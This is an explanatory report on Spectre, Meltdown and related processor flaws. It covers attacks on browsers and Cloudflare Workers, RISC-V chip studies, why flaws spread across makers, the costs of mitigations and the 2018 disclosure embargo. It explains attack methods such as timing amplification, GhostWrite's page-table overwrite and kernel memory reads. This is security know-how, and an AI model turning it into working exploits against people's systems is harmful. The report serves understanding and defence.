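In all these attacks, the victim transiently uses data that the page tables allow it to read. In the bounds-check example, the page tables permit the kernel to read address 5,000, and only the kernel's own code rules it out. No permission check fails, so a processor with a perfect fix for Meltdown can still be vulnerable to Spectre, and kernel page-table isolation doesn't help either.

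It is also hard to point to a faulty circuit, because the predictor, the cache and the rollback all work as intended. Google reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Intel said in a public response, which Horn reproduces, that the methods "rely on common properties of modern microprocessors" and did not mean that a chip was violating its specification. Arm likewise described the speculation as working as intended. These statements were convenient for the companies, but they are consistent with Reineke's definition of a correct processor. Mcilroy and colleagues agree that Spectre is not a processor bug in the usual sense, and call it a fundamental design flaw.

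Spectre also threatens more data than earlier side channels did. Yarom and Falkner recovered a key from GnuPG by watching the program use it, so programmers could concentrate on protecting cryptographic code. A Spectre gadget can fetch data that the victim isn't using.

### Browsers and remote timers

A browser runs JavaScript programs that strangers have put in web pages. It relies partly on bounds checks to keep a page's JavaScript away from other data in the same process (a running program with its own memory). Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program that ran past such a check in Chrome 62 and read private memory from the browser process. JavaScript has no instruction for removing a line from the cache, so their program displaced lines by reading other data. Chrome had already made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the researchers measured time with a second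 thread, a part of the program running in parallel, that counted continuously.

Browser makers responded by making their clocks coarser still and disabling the shared memory that such counters need. Mcilroy and colleagues show why this can slow an attack but not stop it. In their example, a read takes 3 cycles if it hits the L1 cache and 12 if it has to go to L2. At 3 billion cycles per second, the difference is 3 nanoseconds, while the clocks available to most programs advance in steps of 1,000 nanoseconds. But an attacker can repeat the operation and add up the differences, which amount to a full step of the clock after 334 repetitions. With a clock a thousand times coarser, the attacker needs roughly a thousand times as many repetitions.

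Google's engineers concluded that no known software technique could reliably keep data separate within a single process. Chrome now relies on running different websites in separate processes to stop a malicious page from reading another site's data.

Separate processes take longer to start and slow down switching between customers, which is a problem for services that run very large numbers of small programs. Cloudflare Workers instead runs JavaScript from thousands of customers in one process. It freezes the clock while a script is computing and doesn't allow a second thread. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got around these restrictions by exchanging messages with a timer outside the script. Their main attack used a timer on the same physical machine, though another of their timers ran in a data centre about 1,200 km away. Repetition increased the typical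 timing difference between a cache hit and a miss to more than a millisecond, enough to detect despite varying message delays.

The team, which included Cloudflare employees, set up a test customer on the company's production servers and read its login token. They leaked up to 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy, compared with 120 bits per hour in earlier work. At the new rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds instead of more than two hours. They ran the measurements at night on a lightly loaded machine, and the attack worked less well at busy times.

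Cloudflare also had a monitor that looked for signs of Spectre and moved suspicious scripts into separate processes. It acted only after a script had finished, and the researchers found a way to keep theirs running for hours. The company found no indication that anyone had used the weakness against customers. It has since improved the monitor and added hardware-enforced barriers between customers' data.

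Browsers remain a target too. Schwarzl and colleagues list successful attacks on Chrome, Safari and Firefox since 2018. Some of the latest exploit another kind of prediction, which Apple's M2 and M3 chips make about memory reads before the data arrives. Researchers used these predictions to read sensitive data from Safari and Chrome.

### Can Spectre be fixed completely?

Mcilroy and colleagues argue that Spectre will persist as long as processors speculate and programs share a processor's internal state. Nearly every optimisation makes a program run faster or slower depending on hidden state, such as the contents of a cache. One piece of code can change that state, and another can measure the effect with almost any clock by repeating the operation often enough. A processor could pause later to hide the time it saved, but its clock has to keep roughly to real time, so the pauses would have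 to cancel the entire speedup.

Transient instructions can leak data even if they leave the cache unchanged. Kocher and colleagues noted that a transient read would still finish sooner if its data were already in the cache, which could affect when later instructions run. A transient multiplication might also occupy the multiplier for a time that depends on the numbers being multiplied, delaying other work. The researchers had not built these attacks in 2018, but AMD's TSA flaws later turned out to leak data through the timing of other instructions in a similar way.

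These are good reasons to think that timing differences will remain visible, but they do not prove that secrets must affect the timing. A processor could speculate freely with most values and hold back the few that might be secret until it had confirmed its guesses. *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) presents an instruction that does this for a single register. In the bounds-check example, a programmer would apply it to the entry fetched from array1. The core could still run ahead with unrelated work, but it would not start the read from array2 until array1_size had arrived and the check had passed.

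The team added the instruction to a prototype RISC-V processor and tested it on cryptographic programs, which it slowed by less than 1% on average. They also proved that it stops variants 1 and 4 in programs that follow certain rules. The programmer has to label the secrets and protect every value that could leak them, although an automatic checker can confirm that no protection is missing. Labelling secrets is normal in cryptography but much less practical for an entire browser or operating system. Indirect branches and returns still need other defences, and the method doesn't cover leaks through power consumption.

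The claim that Spectre cannot be fixed is therefore too strong for carefully written code on a processor designed to protect it, but much more convincing for ordinary software on existing chips. Those chips cannot distinguish secret values from other data, and stopping speculation at every branch would make them far slower. In 2018, Kocher and colleagues argued that a lasting solution would require changing the architecture to specify what information a processor may reveal. Otherwise, programmers could not know whether their code was safe on present chips, let alone future ones.

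Manufacturers still rely heavily on programmers to mitigate variant 1. In August 2026, AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* described a new technique that starts with a mispredicted branch and transiently overwrites return addresses to chain several gadgets together. AMD lists all its Zen processors as affected. It doesn't consider this a new vulnerability and refers software developers to its existing guidance on Spectre.

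## Why processors from different makers share flaws

Spectre affected nearly every fast processor on sale in January 2018 because it depends on prediction, which every maker of fast processors uses. Meltdown affected mainly Intel's processors because it depends on the processor passing on a forbidden value. Intel kept that design decision from one generation to the next, but most other designs did not share it. Randal notes that AMD's processors were never vulnerable to the first variants of Meltdown, and that Arm has formally proved the same for certain generations of its hardware.

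Processors share a flaw when they share its cause. The cause may be a core that one company reuses for years, a core design that many companies license, an architecture, a performance technique that several makers adopted separately, or an assumption that nobody questioned.

### A core reused for several generations

Makers usually build a new processor by reusing circuits that worked in earlier ones, so any flaw in those circuits carries over to the new chips. The Downfall flaw persisted this way in Intel designs from 2015 to 2020.

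A defect that Intel documented in November 2026 seems to have spread the same way, although it doesn't leak data. It involves Hyper-Threading, Intel's name for running two programs on one core at once, so that the operating system sees two logical processors. According to the erratum (Intel's official notice of the defect), quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Intel Lists Hyper-Threading Bug in 12th to 14th Gen Core Chips*, slow instructions on one logical processor, together with certain internal conditions, may delay the other, and "system software may not behave as expected".

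HardverFokusz.hu's *Hyper-Threading hiba érint több Intel generációt* (2026) reports that the description of the defect is identical for three successive core designs, Golden Cove, Raptor Cove and Redwood Cove. Between them, these cores are used in three generations of desktop chips and several Core Ultra laptop chips. The oldest went on sale in 2021, five years before the notice. The identical wording suggests that the same circuit is responsible in all three designs, but Intel has not said which instructions cause the delay or how long it lasts. The company lists the defect as "No Fix" and says only that the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, may be able to mitigate it.

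Even the manufacturer can misjudge which generations share a flaw, as AMD did with Zen 5.

### A core licensed to many companies

Many chip companies license a core from a specialist and build the rest of the chip around it. This is common with RISC-V, an open architecture that anyone may implement without paying royalties. For example, ESWIN sells a chip that uses the P550 core, designed by the American company SiFive. *Great Expectations*, a performance study by Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues (2026), gives two more examples. Tenstorrent's Blackhole uses SiFive's X280 cores for supporting tasks, and Sophon's SG2044 server chip uses a C920v2 core from T-Head, a division of Alibaba. Chips from two different companies may therefore contain the same core.

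*GhostWrite, a Serious Flaw in the T-Head XuanTie C910 and C920 Cores* describes a flaw in such cores that lets any program read and write all of a machine's memory. Researchers at CISPA explained the cause in a talk, *How secure are commercial RISC-V CPUs*. A vector store instruction copies the contents of a vector register to memory. When the instruction has a particular invalid encoding, the C910 skips the usual address translation and permission check and writes a byte directly to physical memory. A program can use this to change its own page tables, which then give it access to the rest of memory.

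GhostWrite is an ordinary design error that doesn't involve speculative execution. It affected several popular single-board computers and at least one cloud company's servers because they all contained T-Head's cores. The kernel can block it by disabling the vector instructions, but this slows some programs and breaks others, and only a new version of the chip would remove the error.

A core based on another design can also inherit its flaws. heise online's *RISC-V CPU for servers with 12-nanometer technology from China* links the X100 core, made by the Chinese company SpacemiT, to OpenC910, a public version of T-Head's C910 design. The C910 is vulnerable to Spectre, but SpacemiT says the X100 is not susceptible to attacks like Spectre and Meltdown. If the X100 does derive from the C910, that claim can be true only if SpacemiT changed the relevant parts of the design.

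### An architecture that several makers implement

Intel and AMD design their cores separately, but both have to follow the x86 architecture. It requires that when a program overwrites its own instructions, the new ones take effect without any special step. A core keeps instructions and data in separate L1 caches, and may already be working on the old instructions when the write occurs. It then has to detect the change and discard that work. Until it does, it transiently executes the old instructions.

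This flaw, Speculative Code Store Bypass, became public in June 2021. The encyclopedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability* lists all modern 64-bit x86 processors from Intel and AMD as affected, but not Arm's. Arm's architecture requires software to request the update, so Arm cores do not have to detect such changes themselves.

Arm's rule creates a different weakness. After a program changes code in memory, the instruction cache may still hold the old copy. *RISCy Cache Coherence* (2026), another CISPA study, exploits this. The attacker runs the changed code without requesting an update, and the result reveals whether the old copy was in the cache. The attack doesn't rely on timing, so making clocks less precise doesn't help. The researchers tested RISC-V, Arm and LoongArch, a Chinese architecture, and found 12 of 18 microarchitectures affected. A customer who moved from x86 to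 Arm to avoid the first problem could therefore be exposed to the second.

### A technique that every fast processor needs

Spectre affected a wider range of processors because prediction is useful on any architecture. According to Randal, researchers in the early 1970s saw branches and memory reads as serious obstacles to running many instructions at once, but within about a decade they considered these obstacles largely overcome, partly through prediction. The research was public, and every maker had to work around the same slow memory. *Software Mitigation of RISC-V Spectre Attacks* (2022) points out that even designers who write a RISC-V core from scratch must keep up with existing performance techniques, including speculation.

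For this reason, new attacks still affect processors from more than one maker. In September 2026, the VUSec research group disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a form of Spectre variant 2 that targets the compilers browsers and kernels use to generate code as they run. Kovacs (2026) reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that it affects processors from all three companies.

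*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2020) offers an economic explanation. Making a processor more secure slows it down, or uses more power or chip area, and customers usually cannot tell how secure a processor is. A company that accepts these drawbacks alone may lose sales to competitors with faster but less secure processors. This helps to explain why makers have been slow to remove Spectre since 2018. It is less convincing as an explanation of how the flaw arose, because most earlier designers did not know they were trading security for speed.

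### Why simple chips escaped

Some processors were not vulnerable to Spectre because they did little work ahead of time. An in-order core, which starts instructions in program order, may still predict branches and fetch the instructions that follow, but it typically does not let them read from memory until it has confirmed the prediction. The RISC-V Foundation, which then oversaw the architecture, explained that the open-source Rocket core was unaffected because it did not access memory speculatively.

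SiFive said that its processors in 2018 did not speculatively load or remove lines in the data cache. It also noted that some processors without out-of-order execution were vulnerable, so executing instructions in order does not by itself protect a processor.

Some people had considered Arm's Cortex-A53 immune to speculative leaks because it could fetch instructions speculatively but supposedly not execute them. Nemati, Guanciale and colleagues (2020) showed in *Speculative Leakage in ARM Cortex-A53* that it does leak some information through speculation.

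The table compares it with several RISC-V cores. The SiFive and T-Head entries come from a message that Lukas Gerlach of CISPA sent to Linux developers in January 2026.

| Core | Designer | Out-of-order execution | Vulnerable to Spectre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | Open-source project | No | No |
| U74 | SiFive | No | No |
| C906 | T-Head | No | No |
| Cortex-A53 | Arm | No | Some leakage |
| BOOM | Open-source project | Yes | Yes |
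| P550 | SiFive | Yes | Yes |
| C910, C920 | T-Head | Yes | Yes |

SiFive and T-Head each make both vulnerable and unaffected chips. Each company's chips share an architecture, but the vulnerability appears in those with out-of-order execution. This is fairly strong evidence that the use of this performance technique matters more than who designed the chip.

In-order cores can have other flaws. The CISPA researchers found a short sequence of instructions that makes a C906 stop until someone disconnects the power. Any program can run it, and the kernel has no way to disable the feature responsible.

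### The RISC-V study of August 2026

*Building a More Secure World with the RISC-V ISA* (Asanović and O'Connor, 2018) correctly attributed Spectre and Meltdown to a widespread technique rather than to one maker's bug. The RISC-V Foundation said in January 2018 that no announced RISC-V chip was susceptible, and later republished the statement with a note that it "remains accurate today".

As early as the first week, Christopher Celio said in the mailing-list discussion *Are current RISC-V implementations affected by Spectre Attack?* (2018) that BOOM, an open-source out-of-order core, was susceptible to Spectre. He expected fairly simple changes to the predictor to protect it.

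*Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), by researchers at CISPA and KU Leuven, tested all three out-of-order RISC-V processors then commercially available, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), all three were vulnerable to every major Spectre variant, covering bounds checks, indirect branches, return addresses and delayed writes.

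On the C910, the researchers read arbitrary Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second in the first such Spectre attack on real RISC-V hardware. At that rate, reading a megabyte takes about 49 minutes, but a small password file takes only seconds. In their talk, the CISPA researchers demonstrated reading such a file through BPF, the Linux feature that Horn had used in 2018. The RISC-V version lacked a protection that Linux already had for other architectures.

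Part of the reason is that RISC-V has no dedicated speculation barrier, an instruction that makes the core wait for earlier work to finish before it continues. x86 and Arm gained standard barriers soon after Spectre became public, but on RISC-V the researchers had to look for existing instructions with the same effect. Gerlach (2026), in *[PATCH] riscv, bpf*, reports that one, fence.i, stopped variant 1 on all three vulnerable cores. It is meant to make newly written instructions take effect, but on these cores it also empties the instruction cache, which makes it slow.

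The RISC-V architecture doesn't guarantee that fence.i will stop speculation on other chips. A future core could implement fence.i correctly and still execute later reads speculatively. Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ProcReverser*, agree with the CISPA study that developers need to test their mitigations on each processor until RISC-V has a standard barrier that chips support. This is a larger task than on x86, where a few big manufacturers design the cores. The CISPA researchers also want RISC-V makers to add updatable microcode.

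The study gives little reason to expect a new architecture to be free of old flaws. SiFive and T-Head are separate companies in different countries, and RISC-V did not inherit its instructions from x86 or Arm, but the two companies' fast cores still have the same weaknesses. A new architecture can avoid flaws caused by another architecture's rules or by an old core, and using diverse chips would limit how many systems a bug like GhostWrite affects. But a designer who adopts the usual performance techniques will probably reproduce Spectre, at first without the defences that older systems have built up.

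T-Head publishes the design of its C906, so the CISPA researchers could reproduce the crash in a simulation, although they first found it by testing finished chips. An open architecture such as RISC-V doesn't oblige a company to publish its processor design, and Hetterich, Weber and colleagues (2025) note that most commercial RISC-V processors are closed-source.

### Why the flaws stayed hidden

CISPA found GhostWrite and the C906 crash by running the same programs on chips from several makers and comparing the results. If one chip returns a different value or stops responding, at least one of the designs is probably wrong. This method would not have exposed Spectre, because every chip's results are correct after it rolls back its speculative work. Even comparing the chips' caches might not have revealed the flaw, because fast processors from every maker left similar traces there.

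Researchers might have noticed the problem, but Randal observes that most of their work on speculation measured performance and gave little or no attention to security. Kocher and colleagues list several protections that relied on a processor's wrong guesses being harmless, including containers, the separation of programs, and existing defences against cache attacks. Shared assumptions remain a problem. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) describes an attack on both Intel and AMD processors that exploits the assumption that interrupts are harmless.

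By 2017, Flush+Reload had made cache attacks precise and well known. That year, the security researcher Anders Fogh suggested that speculative and out-of-order execution could make such attacks more powerful, but he did not get an attack to work. Horn, at Google, reported both Spectre and Meltdown in June. Paul Kocher independently found Spectre. Teams at Graz University of Technology in Austria and the German company Cyberus Technology each independently found Meltdown before the end of the year.

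Three teams discovered Meltdown within roughly six months, partly because they read the same papers and some knew of Fogh's idea. Criminals and intelligence agencies could read those papers too, which makes it more likely that someone else had also found the flaws. Suppose that all the groups who keep such discoveries secret were together a third as productive as the three teams. They would then make one discovery, on average, in the same six months. If discoveries occur at random, the chance that these groups found nothing in that time is about 37%. This figure is only illustrative, because the assumed rate is a guess and the three teams' work was not fully independent. It does suggest that nobody should have been confident that the secret was safe until January 2018.

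No known attack predates the disclosure. This is fairly weak evidence that none occurred before then because, as Hastings points out, victims typically notice nothing.

Later discoveries have also overlapped. Intel already knew about Fallout when researchers reported it, and two people independently found Spectre variant 4. A group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China submitted its own paper on RISC-V in September 2025, almost a year before the CISPA study appeared. That paper, *Information-flow-analysis-based detection of spectre vulnerabilities in RISC-V processors* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reported eight Spectre variants in the C910 and a version of BOOM.

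Overlaps may become more common as the necessary experiments get easier. Horn had to work out by hand how Haswell's predictors behaved. Lyu and colleagues built a system of AI agents that designs such experiments, writes the test programs and interprets the measurements. They tested it on 16 questions about the C910 whose answers they could check, such as how many return addresses the processor stores. The system answered correctly in 81.3% of attempts, and within five attempts per question it got 15 of the 16 right at least once.

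## Mitigations: how they work, how they were delivered and what they cost

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in chips that people already owned and nobody could rewire. The first mitigations were therefore changes to operating systems, browsers and compilers (the programs that translate source code into instructions), along with microcode that gave software some control over predictors and buffers. Most of these mitigations do extra work each time the processor crosses a security boundary, such as the one between a program and the kernel, so the slowdown depends mainly on how often that happens. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) measured the slowdown on five Intel and three AMD processors dating from 2014 to 2021.

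### Separate page tables against Meltdown

*KASLR is Dead*, a 2017 paper by Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, described the defence against Meltdown before Meltdown was made public. The paper called it KAISER and presented it as a way to hide the kernel's location in memory. Kernels load at a random location each time they start, so that an attacker who has found a software bug doesn't know which addresses to target. Programs could still discover the location by timing how the processor handled different kernel addresses, because their page tables included the kernel's pages. KAISER, later renamed kernel page-table isolation, removed nearly all of those pages from programs' page tables, which also happened to block Meltdown.

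Under KAISER, each process has two sets of page tables. One set covers both the program's memory and the kernel's, and the processor uses it only while the kernel is running. The other set, used while the program runs, leaves out the kernel except for the few pages that an x86 processor needs to enter it. A register holds the address of the tables in use. KAISER stores the two top-level tables next to each other, 4,096 bytes apart, so the kernel can switch between them by changing one bit of that address. The extra tables take up 8 KB per thread and 12 KB per process.

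The few kernel pages that remain in the program's tables are still exposed, so Lipp and colleagues wrote that KAISER prevents Meltdown "to a large extent". It doesn't hinder Spectre. KAISER was originally designed to hide the kernel's location, but *EntryBleed*, by Liu, Ravichandran and Yan, later showed that an attacker could find it despite the separate tables.

### Fences and masked indexes against variant 1

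In the bounds-check example, the core reads a secret because it runs the second line before array1_size has arrived. A fence is an instruction that makes the core wait until earlier reads have finished. If a programmer puts one after the check, the core rejects 4,000 as too large before it can read array1. When Behrens ran the x86 fence, lfence, in a loop with little other work, it took between 4 and 48 cycles, depending on the processor. In a real program it can take much longer, because the core has to wait for any unfinished reads from memory.

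Index masking lets the core continue speculating but makes the index harmless. Firefox's JavaScript engine inserts an instruction before every array access that sets the index to zero if it is past the end of the array. With an index of 4,000 and an array of 16 entries, the transient read fetches entry 0, which the program is already allowed to read. Because the instruction is a conditional move rather than a branch, the core waits for the array's length instead of predicting the outcome.

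The engine uses the same method for data types. A JavaScript variable can hold a number and later an object, so the engine checks the type before using the contents. If the core predicts the wrong type, it may treat ordinary data as an address to read from. The added instruction replaces the object's address with zero when the type is wrong.

JavaScript always tracks an array's length, so the engine can add this protection automatically. In many other languages the compiler doesn't have that information, so kernel developers have to look for dangerous bounds checks and add a fence or a masked access by hand, and any check they overlook is still a possible gadget.

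### Three defences against variant 2

Google's engineers devised retpoline, which stops indirect branches from using the branch target buffer that a variant 2 attacker has trained. It replaces each indirect branch with a function return. The code first makes a call, which records the address of a small waiting loop in both the return stack buffer and memory. It then overwrites the copy in memory with the real destination and executes a return. The core predicts from the return stack buffer that the return leads to the loop, so it runs the loop harmlessly until it has read the copy in memory, then goes to the real destination.

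Retpoline causes a wrong guess at every indirect branch. On Ice Lake, Intel's 2021 server chip, an ordinary indirect branch took about one cycle, and a retpoline took about 50 cycles more. The method protects only software compiled with it. It also depends on the return stack buffer staying intact. Switching to another program partway through a retpoline would disturb the buffer, so Linux fills it with harmless addresses at each switch.

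AMD offered a simpler version, a fence followed by an ordinary indirect branch. This version doesn't work on Intel's chips. In Behrens's tests, it added no measurable overhead on Zen 2 but was slower than the general version on Zen and Zen 3.

The second defence, indirect branch restricted speculation (IBRS), is a setting that stops less privileged code from steering the predictions of more privileged code. Microcode updates added it to existing processors, and the kernel had to turn it on again every time a program made a system call. Behrens found that on older Intel chips it switched off all prediction of indirect branches, even within ordinary programs, which went further than Intel's description. Operating systems mostly used retpolines instead. Intel chips from Cascade Lake (2019) onwards have an enhanced version that the kernel turns on once at startup. They still predict indirect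 branches, but only from earlier branches in the same privilege mode, and the setting adds at most one cycle per branch.

Neither method stops one ordinary program from training the predictor against another. To prevent that, the kernel uses a prediction barrier, an instruction that clears the branch target buffer when the core switches between processes. There is a gap between the clearing and the next prediction, and *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) describes how two MIT researchers used such a gap to read Linux's password file in 18 minutes.

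### Browsers and hyper-threading

Browser makers could act quickly because browsers update themselves. In January 2018, Firefox increased the step size of its clock from 5 microseconds to 20. In the example from Mcilroy and colleagues, an attacker then needs about 6,700 repetitions, which a script can still complete very quickly.

Site isolation, which runs different websites in separate Chrome processes, is the stronger measure. A web page often contains frames from other sites, such as advertisements or payment forms, and browsers used to run many of these in the same process as the page. Google switched site isolation on for nearly all desktop users of Chrome in 2018 and estimated that it increased memory use by 10 to 13%. Phones have less memory, so Chrome on Android at first isolated only sites where people log in. Pages from the same site can still share a process, and site isolation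 relies on the operating system to protect processes from each other.

To stop the MDS leaks, the kernel clears the core's internal buffers before it returns to a program. This is not enough with hyper-threading, because two programs running on one core at the same time continuously share some of those buffers, and the kernel has no chance to clear them in between. The complete fix on affected chips is to turn hyper-threading off. The security-focused operating system OpenBSD had already done so in 2018, and Google did it for Chrome OS in 2019. Apple left the choice to its users and warned that full protection could reduce performance by as much as 40%. Linux keeps hyper-threading on by default even on vulnerable chips, because its developers considered the risk acceptable compared with the loss of speed from turning it off.

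### What the defences cost

Behrens ran each test with Linux's default mitigations, then switched them off one after another to see how much time each added. Identical runs varied by a few per cent, about as much as some of the effects, so he repeated the tests until the margin of error was small.

| Workload | Slowdown on older Intel chips | Slowdown on the newest Intel chips tested |
|---|---|---|
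| Kernel operations (LEBench) | over 30% | under 3% |
| JavaScript in Firefox (Octane 2) | 15–25% | 15–25% |
| Kernel operations in a virtual machine, host's mitigations only | within 3% | within 3% |
| Heavy computation (PARSEC) | usually within 0.5% | usually within 0.5% |

LEBench consists of small tests that do little except call the kernel, so its result is close to a worst case for default settings. The table below shows why these calls became so slow, giving the number of cycles that three of the operations take on six of the processors. A dash means the chip doesn't need the operation.

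| Processor | Switching page tables | Clearing internal buffers | Clearing branch predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Broadwell (2014) | 206 | 610 | 5,573 |
| Intel Skylake (2015) | 191 | 518 | 4,537 |
| Intel Cascade Lake (2019) | – | 458 | 340 |
| Intel Ice Lake Server (2021) | – | – | 836 |
| AMD Zen (2017) | – | – | 7,370 |
| AMD Zen 3 (2020) | – | – | 808 |

On Broadwell, the two instructions that enter and leave the kernel take 89 cycles together. Page-table isolation adds a switch on entry and another on exit, which together take 412 cycles, and clearing the buffers adds 610. A kernel call then takes 1,111 cycles instead of 89, excluding the kernel's own work. On a chip running at 2.4 billion cycles per second, a program that makes a thousand calls a second loses about 0.04% of a core's time to the added cycles, and one that makes a million loses about 43%. Clearing the branch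 predictions takes longer than either of the other operations on these older chips, but it happens only when the core switches between processes, which already takes several thousand cycles.

The same arithmetic explains why estimates of the overhead of page-table isolation vary so widely. Gruss and colleagues put KAISER's overhead at 0.28%, while Behrens measured about 10% for page-table isolation on LEBench. Gruss and colleagues had also made each switch faster. A processor keeps recent address translations in a small cache, and changing the page tables normally empties it. Some chips can label each translation with the process it belongs to, so most translations survive the change. Both of Behrens's Meltdown-vulnerable chips have this feature, and older chips without it can slow down more.

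The mitigations slowed virtual machines less than one might expect. Switching from a virtual machine to the hypervisor is already slow without them, and even a test that constantly used an emulated disk made that switch only tens of thousands of times per second, compared with millions of kernel calls per second in LEBench.

New hardware removed most of the slowdown for kernel-heavy software, because it needs neither separate page tables nor buffer clearing. AMD's chips had never needed either and slowed down much less from the start. JavaScript didn't benefit in the same way, because the newest chips Behrens tested were still vulnerable to variants 1 and 4. Index masking slowed Octane 2 by about 4%, and the checks on data types slowed it by about 6%. The kernel's mitigations for variant 1 had no measurable effect on LEBench.

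The measurements miss some of the slowdown. A reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN (2025) pointed out that such tests cannot detect the effect of protections that a compiler has built in or that microcode applies with no way to disable them. Chips also keep receiving fixes after they go on sale. Phoronix's *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake* reports that an Intel laptop chip launched in December 2023 had fallen to 93% of its original performance on Linux two years later, and that a later Spectre fix measurably slowed several workloads.

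Manufacturers' own tests in January 2018 had shown a similar pattern. On a Skylake server, Intel found performance losses of 0 to 2% in general computing benchmarks, 4% in a simulation of a stockbroker's transactions and 18% in a storage test that wrote data continuously with the processor fully occupied. Microsoft warned that owners of PCs from 2015 or earlier would notice the slowdown more than owners of newer ones.

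Defences that operating systems don't apply to everything can cause much larger slowdowns. Processors have a mode that blocks variant 4 by making reads wait for earlier writes. When Behrens forced it on for the computing tests, which otherwise lost almost nothing, one test slowed down by as much as 34%, and the slowdown was larger on newer chips. Hu, He and Lee (2023), in *SoK*, cite software defences that make programs at least twice as slow, and sometimes eight times.

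One mitigation made some programs faster. Operating systems used to leave a program's floating-point registers in place after switching to another program, in case the second program didn't need them. An attack called LazyFP could leak the registers' contents, so Linux began to save and restore them at every switch. Modern processors have special instructions for this, and using them every time often takes less time than handling the exception that the old method caused when the second program did use the registers.

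A different kernel design could also reduce the overhead of mitigations. Behrens helped build an experimental kernel called Ward, which handles many calls with page tables that contain only the calling process's data. A transient read during such a call cannot reach another process's secrets, so Ward can skip many of the usual precautions. It eliminated up to half of the overhead on older processors. Linux developers have discussed a related idea, address space isolation (ASI). *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a talk at the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, argued that without ASI, fully protecting virtual machines from each other would require the system to clear buffers and halt sibling cores very frequently, with unacceptable overhead.

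### Giving up protection for speed

Linux administrators can turn off nearly all the optional mitigations with one startup setting, "mitigations=off". This is least risky on machines that run only their owner's software, such as many scientific computing clusters. But programs that mostly calculate gain little from it, because the default mitigations barely slow them down. A busy database or storage server gains more because it calls the kernel constantly.

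Linux developers have scaled back their own defences several times. In November 2018 they began applying another variant 2 defence to every program. It prevented two programs on a hyper-threaded core from influencing each other's predictions, but it cut the speed of some workloads by up to half. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, objected that users who cared that much about security would already have turned hyper-threading off. The developers soon restricted the defence to programs that needed it.

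They did something similar with the mode that blocks variant 4. At first, Linux switched it on for any program that used seccomp, a feature that restricts which system calls a program can make. Firefox uses seccomp, so it got both the protection and the slowdown automatically. Linux stopped doing this by default in version 5.16, released in January 2022. Programs can still turn the mode on themselves, but Behrens noted that Firefox had not done so.

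In 2025, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, agreed with Intel to drop Spectre protections from the software that runs computations on Intel's graphics processors. They expected a performance gain of up to 20% and reasoned that the kernel's defences were sufficient. Behrens found that the engines in commercial use for WebAssembly, a compact code format that lets browsers and servers run untrusted programs, either relied on separate processes or didn't defend against transient execution at all.

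### The embargo

Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to chipmakers in June 2017. It normally publishes after 90 days, but it set a much longer deadline after consulting the companies because the flaws and fixes were complicated, according to SecurityWeek's summary of the companies' answers to a US House of Representatives committee. The eventual deadline was January 9, 2018.

Keeping the secret was difficult because Linux developers discuss their changes in public. KAISER provided some cover, since the team in Graz had sent it to Openwall's kernel-hardening mailing list on May 4, 2017, before Google's report, and had honestly described it as a way to hide the kernel's location. In November, the LWN article *KAISER* reported that the developer Dave Hansen had heavily modified the patch and that it would probably enter Linux soon, which was surprisingly fast for a large change that slowed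 the system down. On December 26, an AMD engineer asked the Linux developers to leave it off on AMD's chips, and came close to describing Meltdown by explaining that those chips did not let speculative reads reach privileged data. The technology site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's processors on January 2, and the companies and researchers published their findings the next day, six days early.

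The US government was among those who learned of the flaws from the news. Government Technology's *Intel Confirms Security Flaws Were Kept Quiet for Security Purposes* reports that Intel confirmed this in a letter to Representative Greg Walden. Intel also wrote that it had "no indication" of any malicious use. None of the companies that answered the House committee had told US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, or CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws.

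The Senate's commerce committee held a hearing about the delay in July 2018. Its chairman, John Thune, and other senators had written to twelve companies, and only IBM reported having contacted the US government before January 3, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. Senator Bill Nelson complained that Intel's customers, including Chinese ones, had known months before the US government did (Bay News 9, 2018). Witnesses reasonably inferred that these Chinese companies had probably passed the information to Chinese officials, according to Nextgov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs*.

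Telling fewer organisations about a flaw before it is made public reduces the risk of a leak. But the companies mainly told their commercial partners, and left out some organisations that badly needed time to prepare. CERT/CC, the OpenBSD project and several smaller hosting companies had no advance notice. CERT/CC first advised the public to replace the processor, which was hardly practical because almost every alternative was also vulnerable to Spectre. It soon changed its advice to installing updates.

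### Faulty and missing updates

According to *Meltdown and Spectre*, the website on which the discoverers announced the flaws, patches against Meltdown existed for Linux, Windows and OS X by the day of disclosure. Protection against Spectre took longer. A PC needed new microcode, a new kernel and browser, and recompiled versions of other vulnerable programs. The microcode came with the operating system or in a firmware update from the computer's manufacturer.

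Several of the early updates went wrong. Microsoft paused its January patch for some older AMD machines because it stopped them from starting. On January 22, Intel asked computer makers and cloud companies to stop installing its new microcode, which was causing unexpected restarts on Haswell, Broadwell and other generations of chips. Microsoft then issued an emergency update that only disabled the variant 2 defence. Intel released corrected microcode for Skylake in early February and for other designs over the following weeks.

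The worst mistake was in Microsoft's Meltdown patch for 64-bit Windows 7, which gave ordinary programs permission to read and change their own page tables. A program could use this to read and alter all of the machine's memory directly, without transient execution. The security researcher Ulf Frisk described the flaw in March 2018, and Microsoft corrected it at the end of that month.

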